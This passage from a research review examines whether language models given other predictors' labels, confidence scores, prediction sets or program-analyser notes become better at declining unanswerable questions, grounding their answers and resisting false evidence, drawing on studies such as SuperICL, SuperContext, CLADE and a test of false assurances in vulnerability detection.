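Here U is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and A is the share of answerable ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination, d', is the distance between the two kinds of question on the evidence scale, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two kinds. A higher c means that the model is more willing to answer.

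The invented numbers below are for a language model that gets 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, first alone and then with predictions from one of two predictors.

| | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | d' | c | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 30 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 120 |
| With predictor A | 55 | 26 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 129 |
| With predictor B | 40 | 6 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 134 |

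Predictor A makes the language model decline more often but hardly changes its ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Predictor B improves that ability and leaves the model's criterion for answering unchanged. A developer who counted only invented answers would prefer predictor A, which reduces them from 70 to 45, while predictor B reduces them only to 60. Predictor A also raises the number of correct decisions, because the language model was initially too ready to answer. So even a net gain in accuracy, like the one on SQuAD 2.0, doesn't establish that the model has become better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

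Yang and colleagues' results don't separate wrong answers to answerable questions from mistaken refusals, so discrimination (d') can't be calculated exactly. If every error on an answerable question were a refusal, d' would barely change, from 0.36 to 0.39, while c would fall from 0.64 to 0.08. If ChatGPT instead gave wrong answers to 15% of the answerable questions in both conditions, and its other errors on them were refusals, d' would fall from 1.13 to 0.81. Discrimination would have improved only if many of the additional errors were wrong answers or formatting failures.

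Changing a prompt's wording can shift how readily a model answers by as much as RoBERTa's answers seem to have done. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o declined 72.2% of a set of factual questions when the prompt urged caution and 34.6% when it didn't. With both prompts, it was more likely to decline questions it had got wrong, so it had some ability to tell them from the ones it had got right. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts change how readily models refuse requests more than how well they distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. A fair test of SuperContext would therefore include ChatGPT with a stronger instruction to decline and without RoBERTa's answers. If that produced the same scores, RoBERTa would be unnecessary.

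Discrimination does sometimes improve, and this method can detect it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applied the method to AI agents that should carry out some tasks and decline others. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, discrimination (d') hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, but c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the main change was a greater tendency to act. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, c also rose, but d' increased from 1.37 to 1.78.

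### Evidence that makes models decline less

Evidence can also make a language model too ready to answer. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) tested this in *CLADE* with retrieved pages that were accurate and relevant but not specific enough. One set of questions covered relations between species, such as which species a particular animal eats. Each question offered five species and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The wrong species came from the same genus as the right one where possible.

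The models read a Wikipedia page about the first species. Some pages named the right answer, some named only its genus or family, and others named none of these. Rayeed and colleagues asked every question with and without the page and measured the difference, because some questions are harder than others.

Pages that named only the genus or family lowered the share of questions declined by 2.3 points, averaged over three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while pages that named neither raised it by 12.1 points. The difference is 14.3 points after rounding. With only the genus or family named, the models gave 11.6 points more wrong answers and 2.7 points more right ones than with neither named, and the increase in right answers is small enough to be due to chance. When the models answered from a page with only the genus or family, they were right 22% to 28% of the time, compared with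 20% for random guessing among the five species.

In a second experiment, the models again declined to answer less often, but wrong answers rose by less. Rayeed and colleagues took pages that named the right species and either replaced the species name with the genus or deleted the whole sentence. Compared with deleting the sentence, keeping the genus lowered the share of questions the models declined by 27.7 points and raised the share they got wrong by 6.7 points, so the share they got right must have risen by the other 21 points. However, keeping the genus also kept the rest of the sentence, which may have contained other clues.

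The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the problem too. In a parallel set of questions about which diseases a drug treats, 120 questions had their answer options removed. When the page gave only the disease's family, no model named the exact disease, but 17.5% to 45.0% of the answers named the family, which is incomplete but supported by the page.

CLADE tested passages, not predictions, but a coarse or uncertain label might have the same effect. Suppose a developer asks for a bird's species and the classifier returns "wader", or "curlew" with a score of 0.31. Either label narrows the possibilities without establishing the species, and may lead the language model to treat the question as answerable. Many classifiers must also pick a label from a fixed list, even when none applies. RoBERTa had learned from unanswerable questions and had the option of returning no answer, which may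 be why its predictions made ChatGPT decline more rather than less. Neither Yang's group nor Rayeed's tested this explanation.

Telling models to decline doesn't solve the problem in CLADE, because it mostly made them readier to decline on any page rather than better at recognizing when they should. When Rayeed and colleagues told the models not to answer from a page with only a broad category, the share declined rose by 15.2 points on drug pages that gave only the disease family, but also by 14.0 points on pages with neither name and by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease. On the pages that named the exact disease, the share of right answers fell by 6.3 points.

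### Right answers without support

Better discrimination would not necessarily mean better grounding. A classifier gives a label without a reason, so a language model that repeats correct labels may give more correct answers without having better support for them.

The "lucky guesses" that Tamo and colleagues found among heart diagnoses in EvidenceRL belong to a set of six categories:

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong |
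|---|---|---|
| Record supports the reasoning | Evidence-based | Grounded error |
| Support is weak or unclear | Weakly supported | Unsupported error |
| Record contradicts the reasoning | Lucky guess | Hallucination |

Tamo and colleagues use a scoring model to compare the reasoning with each section of the hospital record. For each section, the score is the estimated probability that the section supports the reasoning minus the probability that the section contradicts it. The score farthest from zero decides the category, with a score above 0.5 counting as support and one below −0.5 as contradiction. They define faithfulness as the share of correct diagnoses that are evidence-based.

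Their results show that accuracy can rise without a fall in hallucination. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on example diagnoses with reasoning raised its F1 score from 37.0 to 49.1. The share of hallucinations barely changed, from 11.6% to 11.5%, while the share of lucky guesses nearly doubled, from 6.2% to 12.2%. When they trained the model with rewards for both correctness and support, its F1 score rose to 54.5 and hallucinations fell to 2.4%. Putting a classifier's label in the prompt is different from fine-tuning, but it could also raise accuracy without a matching improvement in support.

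The size of such improvements depends heavily on which model does the scoring. Training with both rewards reduced hallucinations across five models by 1.5 to 13.4 points according to the original scorer, but by only 0.3 to 1.8 points according to a second scorer that lacked medical training. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) found a similar problem in judging whether a model's written reasoning was faithful. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.

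Sometimes the supplied material can't support any answer. In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined tests in which models read an interview and judge whether the person has particular symptoms of depression. A model might correctly judge that someone has no sleep problems even though the interview never mentioned sleep. Across three language models and four types of prompt, 69.2% to 96.9% of the correct judgments lacked sufficient support in the interview. These figures come from only 87 combinations of person and symptom, and other language models judged whether the support was sufficient.

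None of these prompts included a classifier's label. Adding a correct label might raise the language model's score, but the interview would still contain nothing about sleep. Xu, Zhu and colleagues also report unsupported right answers as a share of all questions, and warn that a model can lower this share by declining to answer more questions. A measure of grounding can therefore mislead in the same way as a count of invented answers.

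A cited passage can support an answer even if the model didn't use it to reach that answer. *SAE-Audit* (2026) had language models predict from a clinical trial's plan whether the trial would be completed, and quote their evidence. It then deleted the quoted passages and asked again. For 37% of the trials, deepseek-v4-flash returned exactly the same probability. This test would be more important if the model were also given a classifier's label, because it could take its answer from the label and then find a suitable passage to quote.

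### Studies that supply a predictor's label

Two studies of chest X-ray reports come close to testing both correctness and support when a model is given a predictor's output. A hallucination in these reports might be a disease that the image doesn't show or a comparison with an earlier X-ray that the model never received.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CCD*, used a classifier to predict 14 conditions from the X-ray image. They added the conditions that scored above 0.5 to the prompt of MAIRA-2, a model that writes X-ray reports, and also used the scores to adjust its word probabilities. MAIRA-2's F1 score on the five most common conditions rose from 16.1 to 27.1.

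Zhang and colleagues present this as a reduction in hallucination, but their main measures compare the generated report with a radiologist's. A report can score higher by including a real finding it would otherwise have left out, even if it contains just as many invented ones. That probably explains part of the gain. The stage that puts labels in the prompt is meant to reduce omissions, and it raised the F1 score to 21.0 without the later adjustment.

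Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, measured hallucination separately. Their system predicts whether a report should mention each condition and whether the condition is present, absent or uncertain. It then passes these predictions to the part that writes the report. Adding only this component produced the following changes:

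| | Without predicted conditions | With predicted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real findings reported (recall) | 0.490 | 0.532 |
| Share of reported findings that are real (precision) | 0.487 | 0.469 |
| F1 score | 0.460 | 0.467 |
| Hallucination rate | 41.5% | 43.9% |

The reports included more real findings and more false ones, so the F1 score and the hallucination rate both rose. This again looks more like a change in readiness to report findings than in the ability to tell real ones from false ones. Adding two components, which retrieve similar reports and weigh them against the image, lowered the hallucination rate to 39.1%. The part that writes the report is a small model trained together with the predictor, so a large language model might respond differently.

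Fan and colleagues also gave the model the correct conditions, taken from the radiologists' reports, for 22 examinations from another hospital. The F1 score rose from 0.07 to 0.46 and the hallucination rate fell from 87.5% to 26.3%. But a stricter measure, which compares the findings and the relations between them, stayed at 0.08. The correct labels improved which conditions the generated reports mentioned but apparently did little for the rest of the content.

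Two physicians reviewed reports from the full system, which used its own predictions, for the same 22 examinations. They found unsupported comparisons with earlier X-rays in 9 reports, down from 20 without the added components. But 20 of the 22 reports contained at least one incorrect or unsupported statement, compared with all 22 without those components. A score based only on conditions wouldn't reflect the improvement in comparisons. The physicians may have known which system wrote each report, and the predictor was only one of the changes.

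A language model can still invent facts when it is given the predictor's reasons along with its label. *NEURON* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model the patient's notes and the features that most influenced a predictor. Gemma3:4b, a small model, sometimes incorrectly stated that the patient was receiving two drugs. Larger models did better. When a language model only explains a classifier's decision, the classifier's accuracy is not evidence that the explanation is sound, as *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media* points out about a system for diagnosing ear infections.

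### What a test of hallucination must measure

A convincing test would include both answerable and unanswerable questions. For each kind, researchers would count right answers, wrong answers, refusals and unreadable outputs, with and without the predictions. They could then adjust the instructions to the language model alone until it declined as many answerable questions as it did with the predictions. If the language model alone still invented more answers to the unanswerable questions, the predictions would have improved its ability to tell the two kinds apart.

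The test would also have to check whether the original passage, record or image supports the language model's claims. If the prediction itself counted as support, a language model that copied a wrong prediction would pass, and one that correctly overrode it could fail.

A single score then needs to cover both correctness and support. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) does this for fact-checking by counting a success only when the model gives the right label and selects adequate evidence for it. Researchers could add the deletion test from SAE-Audit by removing the cited passage while leaving the prediction in the prompt. If the answer stayed the same, it was probably based on the prediction or on what the language model learned in training, rather than on the cited passage.

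## Whether confidence scores tell the model when to disagree

Developers print a confidence score beside each prediction hoping that the language model will keep the confident predictions and reconsider the rest. Xu and colleagues include scores in SuperICL for this reason. Yang and colleagues likewise expect the score to show where the classifier is competent at the task and where it is uncertain.

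Critics reply that a predictor learns its confidence scores from the same data as its answers. On unfamiliar inputs both can go wrong, and the scores may stay high even when the answers are wrong. Even accurate scores may not help the language model. In the calculator tests of Sun and colleagues, they gave no benefit beyond that of a one-line disclaimer.

### Removing the scores

Three groups kept the predictions in the prompt and took out the scores.

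| Test | Predictor alone | Predictions without scores | Predictions with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, ten candidates | 53.04 | 55.46 | 60.84 |
| SuperICL, MNLI | 88.68 | 88.75 | 89.31 |
| SuperICL, SST-2 | 96.44 | 96.67 | 96.79 |
| SuperICL, MRPC | 83.09 | 83.09 | 86.03 |
| SuperContext, ChatGPT average | 79.86 | 78.43 | 80.05 |
| SuperContext, Llama 2 average | 76.84 | 75.68 | 73.89 or 79.08 |

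Confidence scores mattered most in Prophet, where GPT-3 had ten candidates to choose from. Yu and colleagues got 56.04% with one scored candidate, slightly better than with ten unscored ones. A ranked list shows which candidate came first, but not whether it led the second by 0.94 to 0.02 or by 0.30 to 0.28. GPT-3 seems to have needed to know the size of the lead to use the longer list.

In SuperICL, removing the confidence scores lowered accuracy on MRPC, which tests whether two news sentences mean the same thing, to exactly RoBERTa's own accuracy. Without the scores, InstructGPT either copied every RoBERTa label or made overrides that fixed as many errors as they introduced.

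The scores helped only when the prompt contained solved examples. When it had none, InstructGPT's accuracy on MRPC was 83.59% with scores and 83.58% without. Both figures must reflect the same number of right answers, because each of the 408 pairs is worth about a quarter of a point. InstructGPT probably learned from the examples what the scores meant. In one prompt from Xu and colleagues, for instance, RoBERTa is wrong on an example with a score of 0.51 and right on one with a score of 0.98.

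The SuperContext results are harder to interpret. Without scores, ChatGPT matched ELECTRA to two decimal places on seven of the eight tasks, so it probably copied ELECTRA's label every time on those tasks. On the eighth, MNLI, its accuracy was ten points below ELECTRA's, so it must have overridden at least a tenth of the labels, mostly wrongly. MNLI accounts for more than four-fifths of the improvement in ChatGPT's average when scores were added. On the other 13 datasets, ChatGPT did only about 0.2 points better with scores than without.

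Yang and colleagues conclude that confidence scores bring significant improvements for both language models. For Llama 2, this depends on which rows of their results are comparable. With confidence scores, Llama 2 averaged 73.89 without in-context examples and 79.08 with 16 examples. Without confidence scores, it averaged 75.68, but that row is not labeled to show whether the prompts contained examples. On most tasks, the row's figures are close to ELECTRA's on the data used for ChatGPT, whose prompts had no examples. The 73.89 is therefore the more likely match, in which case the confidence scores lowered Llama 2's average by 1.8 points. The true loss may be larger, because the task results behind the 73.89 average only about 71.5 when each dataset counts equally.

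Most of that loss came from two tasks. On STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, Llama 2 got 80.74 without confidence scores, exactly ELECTRA's result, and 45.67 with them. On QQP, it got 78.17 without them and 61.79 with them. A weak language model can evidently do better by copying a label than by also using its confidence score.

### Overrides at high and low confidence

On MRPC, InstructGPT overrode RoBERTa's predictions mostly when RoBERTa's confidence was low. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that InstructGPT used the confidence scores to identify RoBERTa's uncertainty. However, any second model might disagree most often on the pairs that were hard for RoBERTa, even without the scores. The drop to 83.09% when the scores were removed is better evidence that InstructGPT used them.

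The evidence that InstructGPT used the confidence scores well comes from very few cases. On the pairs where RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.7, InstructGPT's accuracy was 75.61%, compared with 63.40% for always reversing RoBERTa's label. These percentages fit a group of 41 pairs, with 31 right answers for InstructGPT and 26 for reversing the label. RoBERTa's own labels would then have been right on 15, so InstructGPT got 16 more pairs right than RoBERTa in this group. On the whole test, it got only 12 more right. If both figures come from the same run, InstructGPT got about four fewer pairs right than RoBERTa where RoBERTa was more confident. This would agree with the harm that Ma, Cao and colleagues found on cases where a small model was confident.

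Yang and colleagues sorted the final answers by ELECTRA's confidence and found that ChatGPT and Llama 2 were more often right when ELECTRA was more confident. They infer that prompts should include the confidence score. But a language model that copied every ELECTRA label regardless of its score would produce the same pattern, because ELECTRA's own accuracy rises with its confidence.

Their counts of overrides by task favour the critics:

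| Task | ELECTRA's labels that were wrong | Labels that ChatGPT overrode | Overrides that were corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5.2% | 0.8% | 71% |
| QNLI | 17.3% | 15.1% | 51% |
| QQP | 21.9% | 1.9% | 69% |
| MRPC | 36.4% | 1.4% | 82% |

ELECTRA did worst on MRPC, where it was trained on pairs of news sentences but tested on tweets and questions from a website. ChatGPT had ELECTRA's confidence score for every pair, yet it overrode so few labels that it could have fixed at most 4% of ELECTRA's mistakes. Its overrides were more accurate on this task than on any other, so more of them would probably have helped. ELECTRA's scores probably stayed high on the unfamiliar text, since most of its scores across all tasks were between 0.9 and 1.0.

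### When a score of 0.95 means 70%

An example shows what a language model can lose by trusting such scores. Suppose a classifier sorts customers' messages into complaints and non-complaints. On messages like those in its training data, 95 of every 100 predictions it scores at 0.95 are right. The company then launches a new product, and customers start writing about different things. The classifier still scores 100 predictions at 0.95, but only 70 of them are right. A language model working alone gets 80 of 100 right in both periods, and the two models make their mistakes independently.

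| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 76 | 56 |
| Only the classifier right | 19 | 14 |
| Only the language model right | 4 | 24 |
| Neither right | 1 | 6 |
| Right answers if the language model follows the classifier | 95 | 70 |
| Right answers if it keeps its own answer | 80 | 80 |

Following the classifier gains 15 right answers before the change and loses 10 after it. The prompt looks the same in both periods, so the scores give the language model no reason to stop following the classifier. If the classifier had given the later messages a score of 0.70, a language model that had an accurate estimate of its own 80% accuracy would have kept its own answers.

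Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), BioMedCLIP, a model that classifies medical images, had an average confidence of 79% on one set of chest X-rays but an accuracy of 49.71%. A similar model, MedCLIP, was almost as accurate on the same images, at 47.60%, but its confidence averaged only 34%. A language model that weighted the two models' predictions by these confidence scores would rely on BioMedCLIP far more than its accuracy justifies.

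### Whether current models act on the numbers

Even an accurate score is useful only if the language model responds to it sensibly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, on four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt named one option as the choice of an independent predictor and gave the predictor's accuracy, from 0% to 100%. It also specified that the predictor, when wrong, picked one of the three wrong options at random.

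Under Bayes' rule, a prediction from a source with accuracy r should multiply the odds of the predicted option by

```
3r / (1 − r)
```

At 25%, the predictor does no better than chance and the result is 1, so the prediction should change nothing. Below 25%, a prediction should make the predicted option less likely. The table shows how often each model chose the predicted option.

| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Qwen | Gemma |
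|---|---|---|
| No prediction in the prompt | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | 79% | 73% |
| 5% | 84% | 71% |
| 25% | 85% | 72% |
| 75% | 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 94% | 75% |
| 100% | 96% | 78% |

Both models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the predictor was never right, according to the prompt. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds of the predicted option by 361, but on average it multiplied them by about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

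When the prompt instead said that a professor thought an option was not the answer, both models moved away from it, so their difficulty seems to have been with the number rather than with negative evidence. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues could not afford to repeat the test on large models, and they gave one accuracy for the predictor rather than a score for each prediction. The prompts also had no solved examples, which InstructGPT had apparently needed in order to use RoBERTa's scores.

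In a related problem, larger models barely changed how often they asked an expert for help when told the expert was more accurate. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Each model could answer a question or hand it to an expert whose accuracy was stated in the prompt. When asking was free and the expert's accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the models should have asked for help 42 to 72 percentage points more often, given how confident they were in their own answers. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. The models had to choose before they saw the expert's answer, so the test measures willingness to consult an expert rather than deference to a prediction already in the prompt.

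Six of the seven models identified the expert's accuracy correctly every time, and all seven identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But when they had to combine accuracies and costs to find the better choice, they succeeded on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. Giving them the expected score of each choice raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%. In three models that also had to answer real questions, however, adding a table of these scores made their own answers less accurate, in one case by 35.6 points.

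A program can make the comparison instead. In a separate test with eight models, You and colleagues held the models' and the expert's answers fixed and used a simple rule to choose the answer with the higher expected score. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than letting the models choose, where a right answer was worth one point before deductions. A rule that used each model's average accuracy did as well as one that used its confidence on each question, or very slightly better, so the individual confidence scores added nothing for these models.

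*BaRe-Mem* (2026) also relies on past performance, using a memory to estimate how reliable each adviser is on the current question. The system consults the advisers only if the estimated accuracy of doing so is higher than that of the central model alone, so advisers must be more reliable to be consulted when the central model is stronger.

### Correcting the scores

Developers can also try to make the scores more accurate before putting them in the prompt. A common method, Platt scaling, passes each score s through a curve:

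```
P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × s + B)))
```

The developer chooses A and B to fit a set of predictions whose correctness is known. Fitting them to labelled examples from after the product launch would lower the classifier's 0.95 to about 0.70. If the developer had only the old messages to fit, the score would stay at 0.95. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that calibrated confidence is hard to obtain when language models use tools.

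*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) tested confidence scores in debates between two language models. Each model read the other's answer, reasons and score before revising its own answer. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, GPT-4o-mini's final accuracy rose from 80.6% in debates without scores to 83.3% with scores recalibrated by Platt scaling. Its partner, Phi-4, rose from 80.4% to 82.7%. The models seem to have made some use of the scores, but they could also check each other's reasons, which a classifier's label doesn't provide.

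Correction is especially necessary when the predictor is a language model that states its own confidence. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), between 78.5% and 95.6% of such scores were the maximum of 100, and the scores had almost no relation to whether the answers were right. Platt scaling could lower these 100s to a more realistic figure, but they would all still be identical.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated without showing which predictions are wrong. If a predictor is right 70% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.70, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the 30% that are wrong. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves, 2026) found that the scores language models give when asked can look well calibrated and still be too coarse to separate answers that are safe to accept from those that need review. A small model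 trained to predict correctness from the language model's internal state did better, but its advantage carried over only modestly to new datasets.

Another approach is to train the language model to use the scores. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, argue that models may ignore or misuse each other's confidence even when it is well calibrated. They reward models for stating accurate confidence and for reaching the right answer after reading other models' confidence. Their full method, which also starts each debate with more varied answers, beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of reasoning questions. Developers who can only prompt a closed model can't use this approach.

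### Prediction sets

A developer can also express uncertainty through the length of the candidate list, so that the language model doesn't have to interpret a number. Conformal prediction does this by producing a list, called a prediction set, that contains the right answer at a rate the developer chooses in advance. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The developer sets aside labelled cases that the predictor did not train on, for example 99 of them.
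2. For each case, the developer subtracts the confidence score of the right answer from 1. A high result means that the predictor thought the right answer unlikely.
3. The developer sorts the results from lowest to highest. For a rate of 95%, the cutoff is the 95th of the 99 results. Suppose it is 0.90.
4. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose result is at or below the cutoff, which here means every answer with a confidence score of at least 0.10.

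The method guarantees that

```
P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α
```

where α is the error rate the developer accepts, here 0.05. A top-ten list always has ten entries and comes with no such guarantee. A prediction set may have one entry when the predictor is sure and a dozen when it isn't. The scores don't have to be well calibrated for the guarantee to hold, because the cutoff comes from how the predictor actually performed on the labelled cases.

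*Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (Pantelidis, Randl and Henriksson, 2025) used such sets as evidence in prompts. The sets came from a simple classifier based on word frequencies. If the 95% set contained only one label, that label was the final answer, and the language model was not used. Otherwise, the prompt included two solved examples for each label in the set, starting with the most probable label, but no confidence scores. The comparison prompts included two examples for every possible label.

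The table gives macro-F1 scores for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over training sets of different sizes.

| Dataset | Labels | Classifier alone | Best prompt with all labels | Prompt with prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 0.808 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Yahoo Answers (question topics) | 10 | 0.333 | 0.627 | 0.626 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in comments) | 27 | 0.139 | 0.286 | 0.326 |
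| DBpedia (types of Wikipedia article) | 14 | 0.901 | 0.991 | 0.960 |

The sets made little difference on the first two datasets but helped on GoEmotions, where the classifier was very poor at choosing among the 27 emotions by itself but could still rule some out. The sets also reduced the number of solved examples in the prompt by 17% to 55%, depending on the dataset.

On DBpedia, Llama did worse with the sets than with ordinary prompting. A 95% set may leave out the right answer in up to 5% of cases, and Llama made almost no errors on this dataset when it could choose from all the labels. It also had no chance to correct the classifier when the set contained a single wrong label. Pantelidis and colleagues see no theoretical reason why their method should do worse than ordinary prompting, but these limits of the design are a reason. They suspect that Llama had seen the Wikipedia articles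 in training, which may be why it did so well alone. A developer with a strong language model could ask for a 99% set, but the lists would be longer.

*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) applies the same idea without a separate predictor. It builds the set from the language model's own scores, then asks the multiple-choice question again with only the options in that set.

The 95% rate is an average over all inputs, so the sets may contain the right answer less often for some kinds of input. The guarantee also holds only if the new cases and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and could have arrived in any order. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) states this condition formally. The messages about the new product would break it. If the developer had set the cutoff on the old messages, a set could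 contain only a wrong label, and the language model would never receive the message.

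## Whether warnings or separate checks stop deference

A developer who can't rely on confidence scores can try having the predictions checked instead. The simplest method is to add a warning to the prompt. On average, this undid the harm from the broken calculator but made little difference with the object detector. The developer can also check the predictions in a separate step, have the language model answer before receiving them, or train it to resist wrong ones.

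Liu and Gao compared the first three of these remedies in the closest controlled test of true and false tool evidence. Their tool is a program analyser, which applies fixed rules to computer code, rather than a trained classifier. The language model can check the analyser's output against the code in the prompt, so checking is more likely to work in this test than with most predictions.

### True and false notes about the same code

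The language models had to decide whether a function, a self-contained piece of a C or C++ program, had a security vulnerability. Liu and Gao took 916 pairs of functions from a public dataset, each pair containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. For every risky operation in a function, the analyser listed the checks that always run beforehand and what the function fails to guarantee. The models read the function and these notes, reasoned step by step, and judged the function vulnerable or safe.

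There were six evidence conditions, which differed only in the notes:

1. No notes.
2. All of the analyser's notes, which were true.
3. Only the true notes about operations that the repair affected.
4. Only true notes about other operations.
5. False assurances, which described the missing check in a vulnerable function as present.
6. False alarms, which described the added check in a repaired function as missing.

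Liu and Gao ran 16,572 of these audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors, though they tested most configurations in only some of the conditions.

Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations in the same functions, so any systematic difference in the verdicts should come from whether the notes were true. Comparing false notes with no notes would have mixed in the effect of drawing attention to a particular operation, which even a true note does.

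Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.07. The notes may have been largely unnecessary. In a preliminary experiment with Python programs, one model made 337 claims about program structure that Liu and Gao could check, and all were right.

### Assurances and alarms

False assurances did more harm than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. In four of seven models tested later, false assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions with false alarms and 67% with true notes.

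The models' written answers suggest why. After a false alarm, a model typically looked at the operation, found the check, and rejected the note. After a false assurance, it more often repeated the claim and moved on. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed a note in 80% of answers with false alarms and 28% of those with false assurances.

False assurances might be harder to refute than false alarms, because showing that a check is absent takes more work than finding one. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to verify the claims. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could refute most of the false assurances but hadn't been verifying them. The gap was wider for whole functions. Among 57 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, it refuted every false claim about 48 of the repaired functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones. It also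 rejected 45% of the analyser's true warnings, so a general tendency to reject warnings may explain part of its success with false alarms.

Accuracy is a poor measure of deference here because some models call nearly every function vulnerable, and a false alarm can't push them much further. Liu and Gao instead measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards their own claim, relative to true notes:

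```
assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)
alarm shift     = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)
asymmetry       = assurance shift − alarm shift
```

They calculated the first shift on vulnerable functions and the second on repaired ones. If models followed both kinds of note equally, the asymmetry would be zero. It averaged 0.13 in the first four configurations. Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction and analysis before testing seven new models, and found an average of 0.16, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.24. The asymmetry was positive in six of the seven. The exception, kimi-k2.6, called 79% of functions vulnerable when given true notes, and neither kind of false note changed its answers much.

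It isn't clear that the same asymmetry applies to a classifier's labels. In Kim's chemical plant study, all 14 wrong labels that language models copied were false alarms. A model given the label "fault" and 52 measurements can't check the label by finding one line of code.

### Eight remedies

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table shows how each changed deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable functions with false assurances, compared with the ordinary prompt.

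| Remedy | Functions used | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to quote the code before relying on a note | First set | +11 |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | First set | +18 |
| The same | New functions | +8 |
| Leave out all assurances | First set | No effect |
| Print the lines of code that the notes cite | First set | No effect |
| Check claims in a separate call and withhold refuted ones | Development set | +6 |
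| Check claims in a separate call and show refuted ones | Development set | +13 |
| The same | Final test | +12 |
| Have the model answer before it sees the notes | Development set | +5 |
| Have it answer first, then show the notes with refuted claims marked | Development set | +6 |

Rewording the assurances looked like the best remedy at first. On the first set of functions, it corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made 1 correct verdict wrong. On new functions, it corrected 10 and made 5 wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liu and Gao concluded that they had overestimated the effect by choosing the best of four prompts on the same functions they used to measure it. Afterwards, they compared remedies on a development set, chose one, and tested it once on 300 new pairs.

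The remedy they chose uses two calls to the language model:

1. The first call contains the function and the analyser's claims. The model marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the code that decides it.
2. The second call asks for the verdict. It contains the function, the confirmed claims, the unclear claims marked as such, and a separate list of claims that the code contradicts.

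In the final test, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy with false assurances from 54% to 66%, correcting 23 verdicts and making 6 correct ones wrong. Its accuracy with true notes didn't change. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84% with false assurances, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. With true notes, the share of vulnerable functions that qwen-plus found fell by 5 percentage points, which could also be chance.

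The 12-point gain probably overstates how much deference the separate check removed. In the final test, false assurances had lowered deepseek-chat's accuracy by only about 6 points relative to true notes, so the remedy raised it above the level reached with true notes. Refuting an assurance amounts to telling the model that a particular safety check is missing, which comes close to describing the vulnerability. Because Liu and Gao put false assurances only on vulnerable functions, a correctly refuted assurance always meant that the function was vulnerable. A real analyser could also wrongly report a check in a function that is safe for some other reason, and refuting that report might lead the model to call the function vulnerable.

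### Why a separate check might work where an instruction does not

When a language model is told to verify claims while also reaching a verdict, it chooses which claims to check, and a false assurance about the claims may lead it to check fewer. In a separate call used only for checking, the model has to return a result for every claim.

The result of a check also has to affect the final answer. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note had no effect, and withholding refuted claims helped less than listing them as contradicted. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models are generally better at fixing a mistake someone has identified than at finding one.

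Several other experiments suggest that noticing a problem isn't enough to stop deference. Yang, Song and colleagues examined the reasoning behind answers that used altered numbers from a code-running tool. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these cases for one Qwen model and 96% for another, and stated the right value in well over half. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user.

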